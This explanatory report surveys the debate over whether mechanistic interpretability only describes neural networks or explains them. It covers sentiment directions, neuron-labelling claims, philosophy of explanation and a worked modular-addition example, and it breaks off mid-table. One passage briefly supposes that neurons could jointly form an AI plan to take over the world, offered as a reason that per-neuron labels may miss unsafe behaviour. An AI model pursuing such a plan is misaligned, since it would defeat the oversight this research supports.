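# Whether interpretability research is merely analysis of models, and how it differs from engineering and scientific discovery

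## What interpretability researchers do, and what the objection says

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, usually by studying the model's internals. These models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. Programmers choose a network's layout and a training procedure, which adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network does well at a task such as predicting the next word of a text. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that looks for the causal steps inside a network that turn an input into an output.

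Understanding a trained network takes research because nobody wrote the procedure that its weights carry out. Anyone who holds the network's file can read every weight and rerun any computation. But when a payroll program prints a wrong figure, an engineer can find the line of source code responsible, and a network has no such line. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes what networks learn as internal algorithms "not written by a programmer". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares training to evolution, because a simple algorithm designed by people produces complicated mechanisms, much as evolution's simple principles produce intricate organisms. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, recalls in an essay that for decades most people took networks to be inscrutable "black boxes",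 and he credits the researcher Chris Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to open them.

### The basic concepts, on one film review

A single experiment can introduce most of the field's vocabulary. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied how language models represent whether a text is positive or negative. They gave models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, ranging from 85 million to 2.8 billion weights, short reviews based on a template: "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". A competent model continues with a word like "great". If the template contains "horrible" and "hated" instead, the model should continue with "terrible".

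While GPT-2 processes the review, it computes a list of several hundred numbers, called activations, for each word at each layer. Unlike the weights, the activations change from one review to the next, so researchers look there for the network's information about this particular review. One can treat each list as a point in a space with several hundred dimensions.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in the space of its activations. One way to find a direction for sentiment is to subtract the average activation over hostile adjectives from the average over favourable ones. Tigges and colleagues tried this and four other methods on the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, and the five directions largely agreed. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every pair, compared with 0.02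 or less for a random direction. The term "feature" is less precise than this example suggests, and Lindsey and colleagues admit that their own notion of it remains fuzzy.

One of the other recipes was a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to recover some property from a network's activations. This one learned a list of weights w and estimated the probability that a review with activation a was favourable as 1/(1 + exp(−w·a)). If a probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it.

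To find out whether it does, researchers intervene on the network by changing an internal part and observing the effect. They may delete an activation (ablation) or replace it with the value from a different input (patching). Tigges and colleagues ran pairs of reviews with opposite sentiment through Pythia-1.4b and swapped only the component along the sentiment direction. With their most effective direction, this reversed the model's sentiment classification on all the template reviews and on 53.5% of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of real film reviews with human labels. A random direction reversed fewer than 1%. The most effective direction had an advantage because it was trained to produce this shift in output under patching. A direction found by simple clustering, without that advantage, reversed 72.7% of the template reviews and 14.8% of the treebank phrases.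 Ablating the sentiment direction throughout the larger Pythia-2.8b also had an effect, cutting accuracy from 100% to 62% on reviews the model had originally classified correctly, where guessing would give about 50%.

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers credit with a particular behaviour. For the template reviews in GPT-2, Tigges and colleagues identified a circuit of nine attention heads, components that move information from one word to another. They report that these heads pick out the adjective and the verb, write a summary of the sentiment onto the later word "movie", and use information from all three words when the model predicts the next one. They say they probably missed some of the circuit.

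In steering, researchers add a direction to a model's activations, or subtract one, while the model is writing. Tigges and colleagues gave GPT-2 the opening of a warm review and subtracted increasing multiples of the sentiment direction. The continuations grew steadily more hostile and stayed coherent. The experimenters were a little wary of this result because steering can push activations outside the range the network normally produces.

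The methods described so far start with a property the researchers already have in mind. When they don't know what to look for, they can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Single neurons are hard to interpret because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual hypothesis, called superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them slightly overlapping directions. An SAE is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation x as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …, where each f is a candidate feature and nearly all the a's are zero. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) liken it to a microscope in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field's methods. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) notes that training an SAE, unlike training a probe, requires no labels, but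 people or other models must then work out what each dictionary entry represents. In the film review, researchers would hope to find an entry that is active on words of praise.

Evaluation, finally, means measuring what a model does or can do, usually by scoring its outputs. For example, Tigges and colleagues had Pythia-1.4b label the Treebank phrases when they prepared their test set, and discarded the 17% that it got wrong. Counting the right answers gives the model's error rate but doesn't show how the model chose its labels. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) call such measurements "behavioral snapshots", and think that knowing why a model produces a behaviour can matter as much as measuring the behaviour.

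### The objection

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) describes the sceptical positions that Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist, often hears about the field. Potts works on interpretability himself and disagrees with most of these positions. He wrote the discussion paper for a meeting on the field's next five years, which Goodfire and Anthropic, two companies that do interpretability research, planned for August 2025.

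One objection Potts lists is "Interpretability is merely analysis". As he describes it, people who hold this view believe that interpretability is inherently about analysis and by definition cannot go beyond it. Taken literally, this is a claim about what the word "interpretability" covers. If someone used the sentiment direction to build a better classifier of reviews, a person with this view could admire the classifier and still say that the interpretability ended when the building began. Potts replies that this defines the field too narrowly. He separately lists the complaint that interpretability has not led to improvements so far. That complaint is about the field's record, since the advances in data selection, network design, fine-tuning and efficiency that drove recent progress do not appear to owe much to interpretability.

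Sceptics who make a related objection, "Analysis is overrated", class AI as an engineering discipline and say that engineering is guided by concrete results, not by anything as nebulous as "understanding". On this view, an account of a network's insides deserves no credit until it produces a result. A milder version, which does not depend on what kind of discipline AI is, is that gathering evidence in a messy way takes fewer resources at this early stage than stopping to work out deeper theories. That is a judgement about timing, so someone who holds it today could consistently drop it in five years. Some sceptics also cite the computer scientist Rich Sutton's Bitter Lesson, that scaling up simple systems beats tailoring systems with human knowledge.

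The view that interpretability is "merely analysis" is about what the field does, while the view that it is "overrated" holds that this work is worth little. Someone who accepts only the first view could think interpretability as valuable as astronomy, which studies stars without improving them.

Both also concede more than some critics would, because a person who calls interpretability merely analysis accepts that the analysis gets done. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* questions whether the analysis can succeed at all, on the ground that scientists who study large complex systems tend to turn to emergent patterns and statistical descriptions instead of taking the system apart at the smallest scale.

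Besides, the field chose the word "analysis" for itself. The main conferences on natural language processing have had a track for "interpretability and analysis" since 2020. In *From Insights to Actions*, a study of that track's influence, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) include in this category every paper that aims at a deeper understanding of how language systems behave or work. Huang (2025) also uses the word in the title of a Stanford lecture, *Model Analysis and Interpretability*, which covers stress tests of behaviour as well as probes and interventions. Only the word "merely" makes the description dismissive, and it can be applied to engineering too. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) complain that practical demonstrations in interpretability risk being dismissed as "merely engineering". They also report "mounting concern" that much of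 the field's work has had no practical effect, so the scepticism that Potts recorded has not gone away.

### Three claims inside one charge

People who call interpretability mere analysis have different faults in mind, and the vocabulary makes these easy to confuse. Mosbach and colleagues advise researchers to go beyond "merely descriptive" findings and produce ones that lead to new ways of building or using systems. A philosopher of science would expect the alternative to "merely descriptive" to be explanation. It helps to separate three claims, though this distinction is this report's own and does not come from Potts or the other works named so far.

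One claim in the objection is that interpretability describes networks but does not explain them. Here, a description is a true account of what is in a network or what it does, but not of why the behaviour occurs. An explanation says why the behaviour occurs and what would change it. "Favourable and hostile reviews lie at opposite ends of this direction" is a description. "The model wrote 'terrible' because the activations pointed the hostile way at these words, and would have written 'great' had they pointed the other way" may be an explanation, depending on criteria that philosophers dispute. Some people who teach interpretability agree that part of the field's output is not explanation. *From Approximation to Emergence*, for example, classes probes and pictures of attention as useful clues that are not, by themselves, mechanistic explanations.

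The claim about improvement is that interpretability studies networks without making them better. This complaint could hold even if a finding were true and completely explained a behaviour. Assessing it requires checking whether anyone has built a better model because of a finding, and whether a method that took less effort would have worked as well. Mosbach and colleagues describe the standard criticism of the field as a lack of insights that people can act on, especially to improve models. Zhang and colleagues make a similar complaint about earlier reviews of mechanistic interpretability, which they say treat it as an "observational science" and pursue understanding for its own sake.

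The claim about generality is that interpretability collects facts about individual models and discovers nothing that holds beyond them. The nine attention heads belong to one model from one training run. In a different run, other heads might have done the same job, or something other than heads might have done it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) uses the usual term, universality, for the question of whether the features and circuits found in one model for one task exist in other models and tasks. Mosbach and colleagues surveyed 138 people in natural language processing, and a quarter of the answers to a question about what the field lacks mentioned a big picture or a unified understanding. They advised working towards general truths about architectures and behaviours rather than results about particular models.

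*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes a network with 4,096 units that was trained on 82 million Amazon reviews only to predict the next character. One of its units turned out to track sentiment. A threshold on that unit's value sorted IMDB film reviews into favourable and hostile with 92.30% accuracy. When the researchers fixed the unit at a positive or negative value while the network wrote, the reviews it produced mostly took on the corresponding tone.

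A reader can accept the claim about explanation and reject the other two. Nobody had shown how the network computed the unit's value from a string of characters, or why predicting characters should produce such a unit. *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), OpenAI's own announcement, conceded that the underlying phenomena "remain more mysterious than clear". The same reader can still think the unit is useful, since adjusting it changes the tone of generated text, and that the finding is general. OpenAI believed that the phenomenon was "not specific to our model", and six years later Tigges and colleagues found a sentiment direction in networks of quite a different design.

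Her colleague accepts the explanation. Turning the unit down makes the review negative, so the unit's value is why the review is negative, and he expects to find similar units in other networks. But he doesn't see how finding the unit improved the network. Training had already made the network good at sentiment, and the discovery didn't change its accuracy. A classifier that used all 4,096 units scored 92.88% on the same film reviews, slightly more than the unit alone, and the best rival system at the time reached 94.09%.

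A reader could also accept that the unit explains the text's tone and is useful for controlling it, but doubt that anyone has learned something about neural networks in general. OpenAI studied one network, trained only on product reviews, and reported that it performed worse the more a text differed from them. *Interpretability and Feature Representations*, a later re-examination of the sentiment neuron, urges caution in interpreting features at the level of neurons. It cites evidence that a network's reliance on interpretable neurons may be a sign of overfitting, which means fitting the training data too closely to do well on other data. A reader persuaded by this would consider OpenAI's belief in 2017 that the phenomenon was general to be a conjecture from a single case.

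## The case that inspecting a network only describes it

### An exact description that explains nothing

Anyone who studies a neural network already has a complete description of it, since the weights and the program that runs them can be written out as one enormous function. Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that this description would be useless on its own for explaining what the network does in a specific context. If GPT-2 finished a film review with "terrible", a correct list of the billions of multiplications that produced the word would not explain why GPT-2 finished the review that way.

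The two philosophers call it the "re-description fallacy" when people restate what a language model does as next-word prediction or matrix multiplication and think they have settled what the model is capable of. Resolving disputes about a model's capabilities depends on knowing its causal mechanisms, which the restatement doesn't reveal.

A sceptic can use the same point against interpretability. If the full arithmetic explains nothing, then labelling a small part of it "sentiment" may only redescribe that part more briefly. This objection applies most easily to probes. Millière and Buckner imagine someone throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond, and an instrument good enough to recover the word from the ripples. Nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Similarly, a successful probe may show only that information can be recovered from a network's activations,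 not that the network represents it.

But Millière and Buckner, who raise the fallacy, go on to recommend mechanistic interpretability. The giant function leaves out which parts produce a given behaviour and how they interact, and researchers can look for that by changing the parts one at a time. So the fallacy helps critics less than they might hope. It shows that an account of a network's insides can be exact and complete and still explain nothing, so a finding must be more than true to count as an explanation, but it doesn't settle whether any particular finding meets that standard.

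### Intuitions and claims that could fail

Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos (2020) worry less about what inspection could achieve than about how researchers do it. In *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research*, they argue that much of the literature builds intuition when it should make falsifiable claims. Their case studies are two popular methods: saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision, and single-neuron studies, which look for the inputs that activate a neuron most. Both produce pictures that persuade because people recognise something in them, but researchers often publish these pictures without saying what observation would count against their interpretation.

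Some evidence supported their worry. Image networks contain neurons that respond much more to one class of object than to the rest, and these had looked important because they were easy to describe. In another paper of the same year, *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty that discouraged such neurons. One network's test accuracy rose by more than 2%, and another lost nothing when they cut the selectivity by a factor of 2.5. The networks could largely do without the neurons that people found easiest to describe. Newer methods still have this problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists several that give plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

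This complaint is about researchers' habits, which Leavitt and Morcos suggest correcting by starting from an intuition, turning it into a hypothesis, and testing it. Some researchers already do this. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, swapped the sentiment component between reviews. If the model's classification had stayed the same, their claim would have failed.

However, a falsifiable claim can still be only a description. "This neuron responds to dogs" could turn out to be false, but even if it passes every test, it doesn't explain why the network called a particular photograph a wolf.

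### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) wanted to test methods of inspection on a system that already had an accepted explanation. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* they applied the standard tools of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles. The simulation tracked 3,510 transistors while the chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers know that the transistors in such a chip make up logic gates, that the gates make up adders and registers, and that these carry out a program's instructions in time with a clock.

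Jonas and Kording removed the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study lesions. Removing any one of about 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of a similar number had no effect. Removing any one of a smaller group stopped only one game. A neuroscientist might well call the ones that stopped only Donkey Kong the "Donkey Kong transistors", but that would be badly wrong, because they carry out simple operations, such as addition, that aren't specific to that game.

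Jonas and Kording also compared each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Some transistors were clearly tuned to particular brightness levels, as neuroscientists report for cells in the visual system, although no transistor in the chip has the function of representing brightness. A technique that summarises the activity of all the transistors as a few recurring patterns did better. Some of its patterns matched the clock and the memory read-write signal, but an analyst would need to know about those signals already to recognise them. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found real structure in the data but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information.

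This experiment is uncomfortable for interpretability researchers for two reasons. First, Jonas and Kording had perfect information about the chip and could repeat any run as often as they liked. Dean Ball, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, counts perfect information about a network's insides as a big advantage over most natural sciences. Second, removing a transistor is an intervention, the same operation as ablating part of a network. It correctly showed that Donkey Kong depended on certain transistors, but the natural interpretation of that result was still false.

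However, the chip can be explained in terms of its parts, and the experiment shows that testing them one at a time can miss that explanation. Someone who had traced the wiring, grouped transistors into candidate gates and tested what each group computed might have found the adder. Researchers who look for circuits in networks are attempting something similar. But nobody has a list of what to look for in a trained network, whereas the engineers knew to look for adders because people had designed the chip around them.

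### Explaining the recipe instead of the result

Kording returned to the subject with Timothy Lillicrap in *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019). They observe that a programmer can specify a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code. After training, the network has millions of weights, which hold what it has learned about many kinds of objects and scenes. Only the architecture, the objective (the score that training tries to improve) and the learning rule can be stated compactly. Lillicrap and Kording think understanding comes from these, and they conjecture that the same holds for brains. If they are right, people who study the trained weights can expect to produce a very long description of what the network has learned.

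The training recipe explains individual behaviours poorly because it is the same for all of them. The same hundred lines of code produced the network's successes and its errors, so an engineer can't use them to work out why it mistook a husky for a wolf. The code would have produced a network that recognises different things if it had been run on different photographs. An account of one behaviour may also be short, even if an account of the whole network would be very long.

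In *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), Naomi Saphra calls for studying how a network develops during training. She compares researchers who study only the finished model to people who explain a species' traits without evolution. Some of what these researchers find may be vestigial, left over from early training and no longer useful, like the sightless eyes of a cave fish. A researcher could describe such a feature accurately and still be wrong to assign it a purpose in the finished network. Saphra's argument counts against inspecting a network only at the end of training, but not against inspection itself, because finding out when a structure appeared requires recognising it at each stage.

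In their AI Frontiers essay on the "misguided quest", Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) go further and doubt that an explanation people could use exists. They see neural networks as complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose behaviour does not reduce to a few simple mechanisms. A model may take up terabytes, and they think it may be impossible to compress that into something a person can understand. They recommend working from the top down, by studying representations that are spread over many neurons and that researchers can read and adjust. This is still research on a model's internals, and steering along a sentiment direction would be a modest example. Their objection is therefore to the level at which researchers look for explanations. A higher-level account can still explain, as when a meteorologist explains a storm by fronts and pressure without describing molecules.

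Cheng (2026) tries to prove this pessimistic view in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*. If a set of human-readable rules fully described a language model, those rules would amount to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers in the 1980s built by writing specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. Expert systems are much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such rules exist and that whatever makes the models better must be what human-readable rules leave out.

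The comparison with history is the weak step in the argument. The expert systems that failed were written by hand from interviews, so their failure is little evidence about a rule set extracted from a trained network, which might be millions of times longer. The argument also assumes that explaining a model means predicting its behaviour on every input, and by that standard biologists have not explained digestion. Cheng does accept that partial findings about features and circuits have scientific and safety value.

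### A claim that most neurons are readable

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on single neurons too early. He had earlier helped establish superposition, the hypothesis he now rejects. The standard evidence for superposition included a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both.

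That reinterpretation can be proved wrong, as Leavitt and Morcos wanted. If the neuron detects pointed shapes, it should respond to other pointed things and ignore round ones. According to the Hindustan Times, it also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

Cammarata offers an explanation for many other mixtures based on training history, the kind Saphra had asked for. He found a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization. Someone who saw only the neuron after training might think its inputs were unrelated.

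Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B, an open language model, drew the most attention. A neuron in such a model can take positive or negative values, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

He acknowledges that these numbers are uncertain. They come from what he calls preliminary audits, and they change with the cut-off for ignoring weak activations and with what counts as "one thing". The labelling tool also made mistakes. Because it considered only the text before a word, it gave a neuron for the Titanic some "unrelated jobs" when the neuron was often just detecting that "boat" was about to come next. When Cammarata looked more closely at some small sets of neurons and considered only strong activations, he estimated that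 closer to 97% were not arbitrary mixtures.

### How Goodfire tested its labels

The technical paper that Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November 2026. Its first author, Curt Tigges, also led the 2023 sentiment study. The paper examines a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is a mixture-of-experts model. It sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many sub-networks called experts.

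They first asked how many neurons matter at a time. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each run, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drove a given neuron and which later ones its output affected, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that had much larger effects than the others. Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each, and a separate judge model used the descriptions to make predictions.

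The predictions were good, though some of the tests were easier than they sound. The judge could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but only in comparison with random text. A label like "Colorado" would do well on that test even if the neuron responded to something narrower. In a harder test, the experimenters switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values that the judge had worked out from the description, which repaired 73% of the damage they considered repairable. In the most impressive test, the judge used the descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. That would be unlikely if the labels merely summarised the examples their author had seen.

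These results support the general claim that short labels can predict what neurons do. They don't confirm the 90% figure, which comes from another model and counts jobs instead of testing predictions. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) is an outside test of the sparsity result. It measured what share of its neurons a model must keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Goodfire's model, the share was 12% once the ranking also covered the shared expert, an always-on sub-network that Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had left alone. They had kept about 8% of the neurons they ranked. As of 28 November, inneratom-ai had announced but not published a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

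### Why 1.7% and 90% are not comparable

Many readers compared the 90% with a 2023 figure from Cammarata's project at OpenAI, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. In his newsletter, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the new work but warned that the two figures were not directly comparable.

The earlier project covered all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron from examples, then tried to predict the neuron's activations on other text from the explanation alone. The 1.7% were the neurons that scored above 0.7 out of 1 for how closely the predicted activations matched the real ones. The new estimate differs in the model, the tools, the thing counted (poles instead of whole neurons) and the standard for success. A neuron can easily have one main job by the new standard and fail by the old one if its label fits the strong activations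 but predicts the weak ones badly.

The Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. This is the closest thing to a fair comparison because the model is the same. Sampling error is about four percentage points either way, so it can't explain the jump from 1.7%. Better tools and a more lenient standard could each explain some of it, but the two figures don't show how much.

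### Nanda's objections

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thought Cammarata's standard for what counts as a single meaning was too loose. Several of the essay's examples still looked to him like neurons with more than one meaning, and he did not consider the essay "a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Christopher Potts, who defends the field against most of its critics, was even less convinced. He saw little more than a hunch in the essay, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

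The looseness matters because a clever enough observer can find something in common among almost any set of things. Ball invents a neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, and proposes that all of them are manufactured in Italy. If a neuron with mixed inputs counts as doing one job once somebody thinks of a connection, the 90% claim can't be proved wrong and so is not very informative. Cammarata did settle some cases by checking. One neuron fired on "pr", on some encoded web addresses and on some Bengali text, and when he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" there too. The "iy" neuron is a harder case because, although its history connects its inputs, a person who knew only its label would not predict that it fires on "do it yourself".

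The word "job" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to what activates a neuron or to what the neuron contributes to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model towards the word "John" when the text is about either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron has two unrelated jobs if judged by its inputs, but only one if judged by its output. The automatic description of when it fires does not mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. That supports Cammarata's view of what neurons do, but leaves Nanda's complaint about what they respond to largely unaffected.

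### What a correct label for every neuron would leave unexplained

Even if Cammarata is right and someone correctly labels every neuron in a model, Jonas and Kording's chip suggests that the labels would not explain how the neurons work together. Engineers know exactly when each transistor in the chip switches, but nobody could explain Donkey Kong from a list of those switches, because the explanation lies in how the transistors combine. Nanda makes the same point about safety in the Hindustan Times. A neuron for pointed objects and one for socks might together be part of a plan to take over the world, and nobody could tell from either label.

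The combinations of neurons are large. inneratom-ai found that bigger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a greater number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An account of a single predicted word that cited 286,000 correctly labelled neurons would be better than a list of multiplications, but perhaps not much better. Some questions may need far fewer neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent things related to the fact, so a person could still read how the model recalled it.

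Labels for neurons also omit attention heads, such as the nine in the sentiment circuit, and the weak activations. Dropping these activations has little effect on average, but an average over ordinary text could hide a rare behaviour that depends on them, and rare behaviours are often the ones that worry people. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on unusual material, such as jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, and proposes a standard for any explanation: it should help people predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would.

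Cammarata answers that understanding accumulates. He compares it to a jigsaw or a crossword, where each solved part constrains the rest, and expects AI agents to do much of the work. If so, an explanation would start with the labels, and researchers would go on to study how neurons combine. He also suggests that this might be most of what the field needs, but calls that suggestion highly speculative. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models, a figure also reported by *Media Monitor*.

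## The case that interpretability explains behaviour

Even if the sceptics' arguments are right, interpretability could explain something, as long as its findings do more than state truths about a network. Defenders need to say what more a finding must do. Philosophers of science worked on that question long before anyone asked it about neural networks, and their answers now shape the debate.

### What an explanation has to do

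James Woodward argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that an explanation shows what would have happened if things had been different. A barometer's needle falls before a storm, so it predicts storms well. But pushing the needle down won't cause a storm, whereas a drop in air pressure affects both the needle and the weather. The pressure therefore helps explain the storm, and the needle doesn't. Philosophers call this view interventionism because it depends on what happens when somebody changes one factor without affecting the outcome in any other way.

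Neural networks suit interventionism unusually well, since an experimenter can change one activation and leave everything else alone. When Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues swapped the sentiment component between two film reviews, they learned how the model would have classified a review if that component had been different. This explains part of the model's behaviour by Woodward's standard, though it doesn't show how the component arose or what later layers did with it. Explanation comes in degrees, because an account explains more when researchers can use it to answer more of these what-if questions.

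In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver hold that an explanation should give the steps between the start of a process and its finish. They describe a mechanism as parts and activities organised so that they regularly produce some change. One of their examples is a nerve cell passing a signal to its neighbour. The signal opens channels in the cell's membrane, calcium flows in, the cell releases a chemical, and the chemical crosses a gap and binds to the next cell. Neither a list of these parts nor the fact that stimulating one cell excites the other would by itself explain how the signal passes.

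Craver later distinguished models that only "save the phenomenon", by reproducing it accurately, from models that explain it. His best-known example is the set of equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the nerve impulse. They fitted the equations to their measurements of how easily ions crossed the membrane, and the equations reproduce the impulse very well. But Hodgkin and Huxley didn't know what let the ions through, and Craver thinks the equations didn't explain the impulse until biologists found the ion channels. Other philosophers think equations already explain a phenomenon if they correctly predict the effects of interventions.

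Part of the disagreement over interpretability comes from the difference between Woodward's and Craver's standards for explanation. Someone who accepts Woodward's standard can point to hundreds of experiments in which changing an activation changed a model's output, but someone who accepts Craver's will want to know how the first change led to the second.

### Studying networks as biologists study organisms

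In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) apply the mechanistic account to neural networks. Training gives parts of a network specialised roles that its programmers did not anticipate. They conclude that the best way to investigate a sufficiently complex network is the way biologists investigate an organism, by breaking its behaviour down into simpler functions, finding the parts that carry them out, and trying to put the whole back together.

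Many tools for explaining AI, such as saliency maps, have the narrower purpose of explaining a single decision. Kästner and Crook illustrate the difference with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A saliency map that highlighted the label would correctly show that it mattered, but not why the label outweighed the fruit. By studying the model's internals, researchers found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This made the mistake easy to explain, and anyone who knew about these neurons could have predicted it.

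Their main example comes from InceptionV1, the image-recognition network with the neuron for cats' faces and car fronts. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied its curve detectors in work published in the online journal *Distill*. They generated the image that most strongly activated each neuron and sorted the neurons in the first five layers into families. They followed the connections from the neurons that seemed to detect curves back towards the input. Simple edge filters feed neurons for rough line segments, these feed neurons for lines and early curves, and those feed the curve detectors. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences can describe what it does.

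The team also tested a rival hypothesis, that the neurons responded to a particular set of curved objects and not to curves in general. When shown artificial images, the neurons still responded to curves of any colour, filled in or not. Finally, a member of the team built a curve detector by setting its weights by hand, using only what they had learned about the circuit. It responded to test images much as the trained one did. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, the philosopher Deborah Mayo's term for one that a false hypothesis would probably fail.

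The microprocessor experiment produced no comparable result. Someone who believed in "Donkey Kong transistors" could not have used that belief to design a working chip. A hand-built copy doesn't prove the account correct by itself, because two different designs can respond alike, but the team that studied curves had also traced the connections in the original network. The larger limitation is that curves are among the simplest things an image network detects, and success in its early layers is weak evidence about how a language model writes an essay.

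Kästner and Crook reply to several objections of this kind. One is that a network has too many parameters. They answer that patterns recur. For example, many curve neurons are rotated versions of one another, so one explanation covers them all. Critics might also object that biologists don't understand brains either. Kästner and Crook reply that AI researchers know a network's design and training data, can perform any experiment exactly, and can choose to build networks that are easier to study. Knowledge and control were not enough for Jonas and Kording, so the freedom to build networks that are easier to study may matter more.

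### A network that adds by turning a dial

Researchers have explained one small network from input to output in enough detail for a reader to check the arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied transformers (the type of network behind modern language models) that had learned modular addition. Adding modulo 7 is like adding hours on a seven-hour clock. 3 + 6 gives 2, because 9 is one full turn plus 2.

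The main network in the study added pairs of numbers modulo 113. It had one layer with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and it trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly got the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

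Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns each number into an angle. With the smaller modulus of 7, each unit is a step of one seventh of a full turn, or about 51.4°, so the input 3 becomes 154.3° and the input 6 becomes 308.6°. The network does this at several frequencies at once. At frequency k, each step is k times as large, so a number a becomes an angle of 2πka/7 radians.

The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, and has to get from these to the cosine and sine of the sum. The attention heads and neurons do this by means of two identities from school trigonometry:

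cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For the inputs 3 and 6 at frequency 1, the first identity gives (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) ≈ −0.22. This is the cosine of 462.9°, the sum of the two angles. A full turn doesn't change the cosine, so it is also the cosine of 102.9°, which is two steps round the circle. The network therefore needs no separate step to subtract 7.

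It then gives each possible answer c a score, by adding up how well c fits at each frequency:

score(c) = cos(2π(a + b − c)/7) + cos(4π(a + b − c)/7) + cos(6π(a + b − c)/7)

With a = 3 and b = 6, the terms are as follows.

| Possible answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
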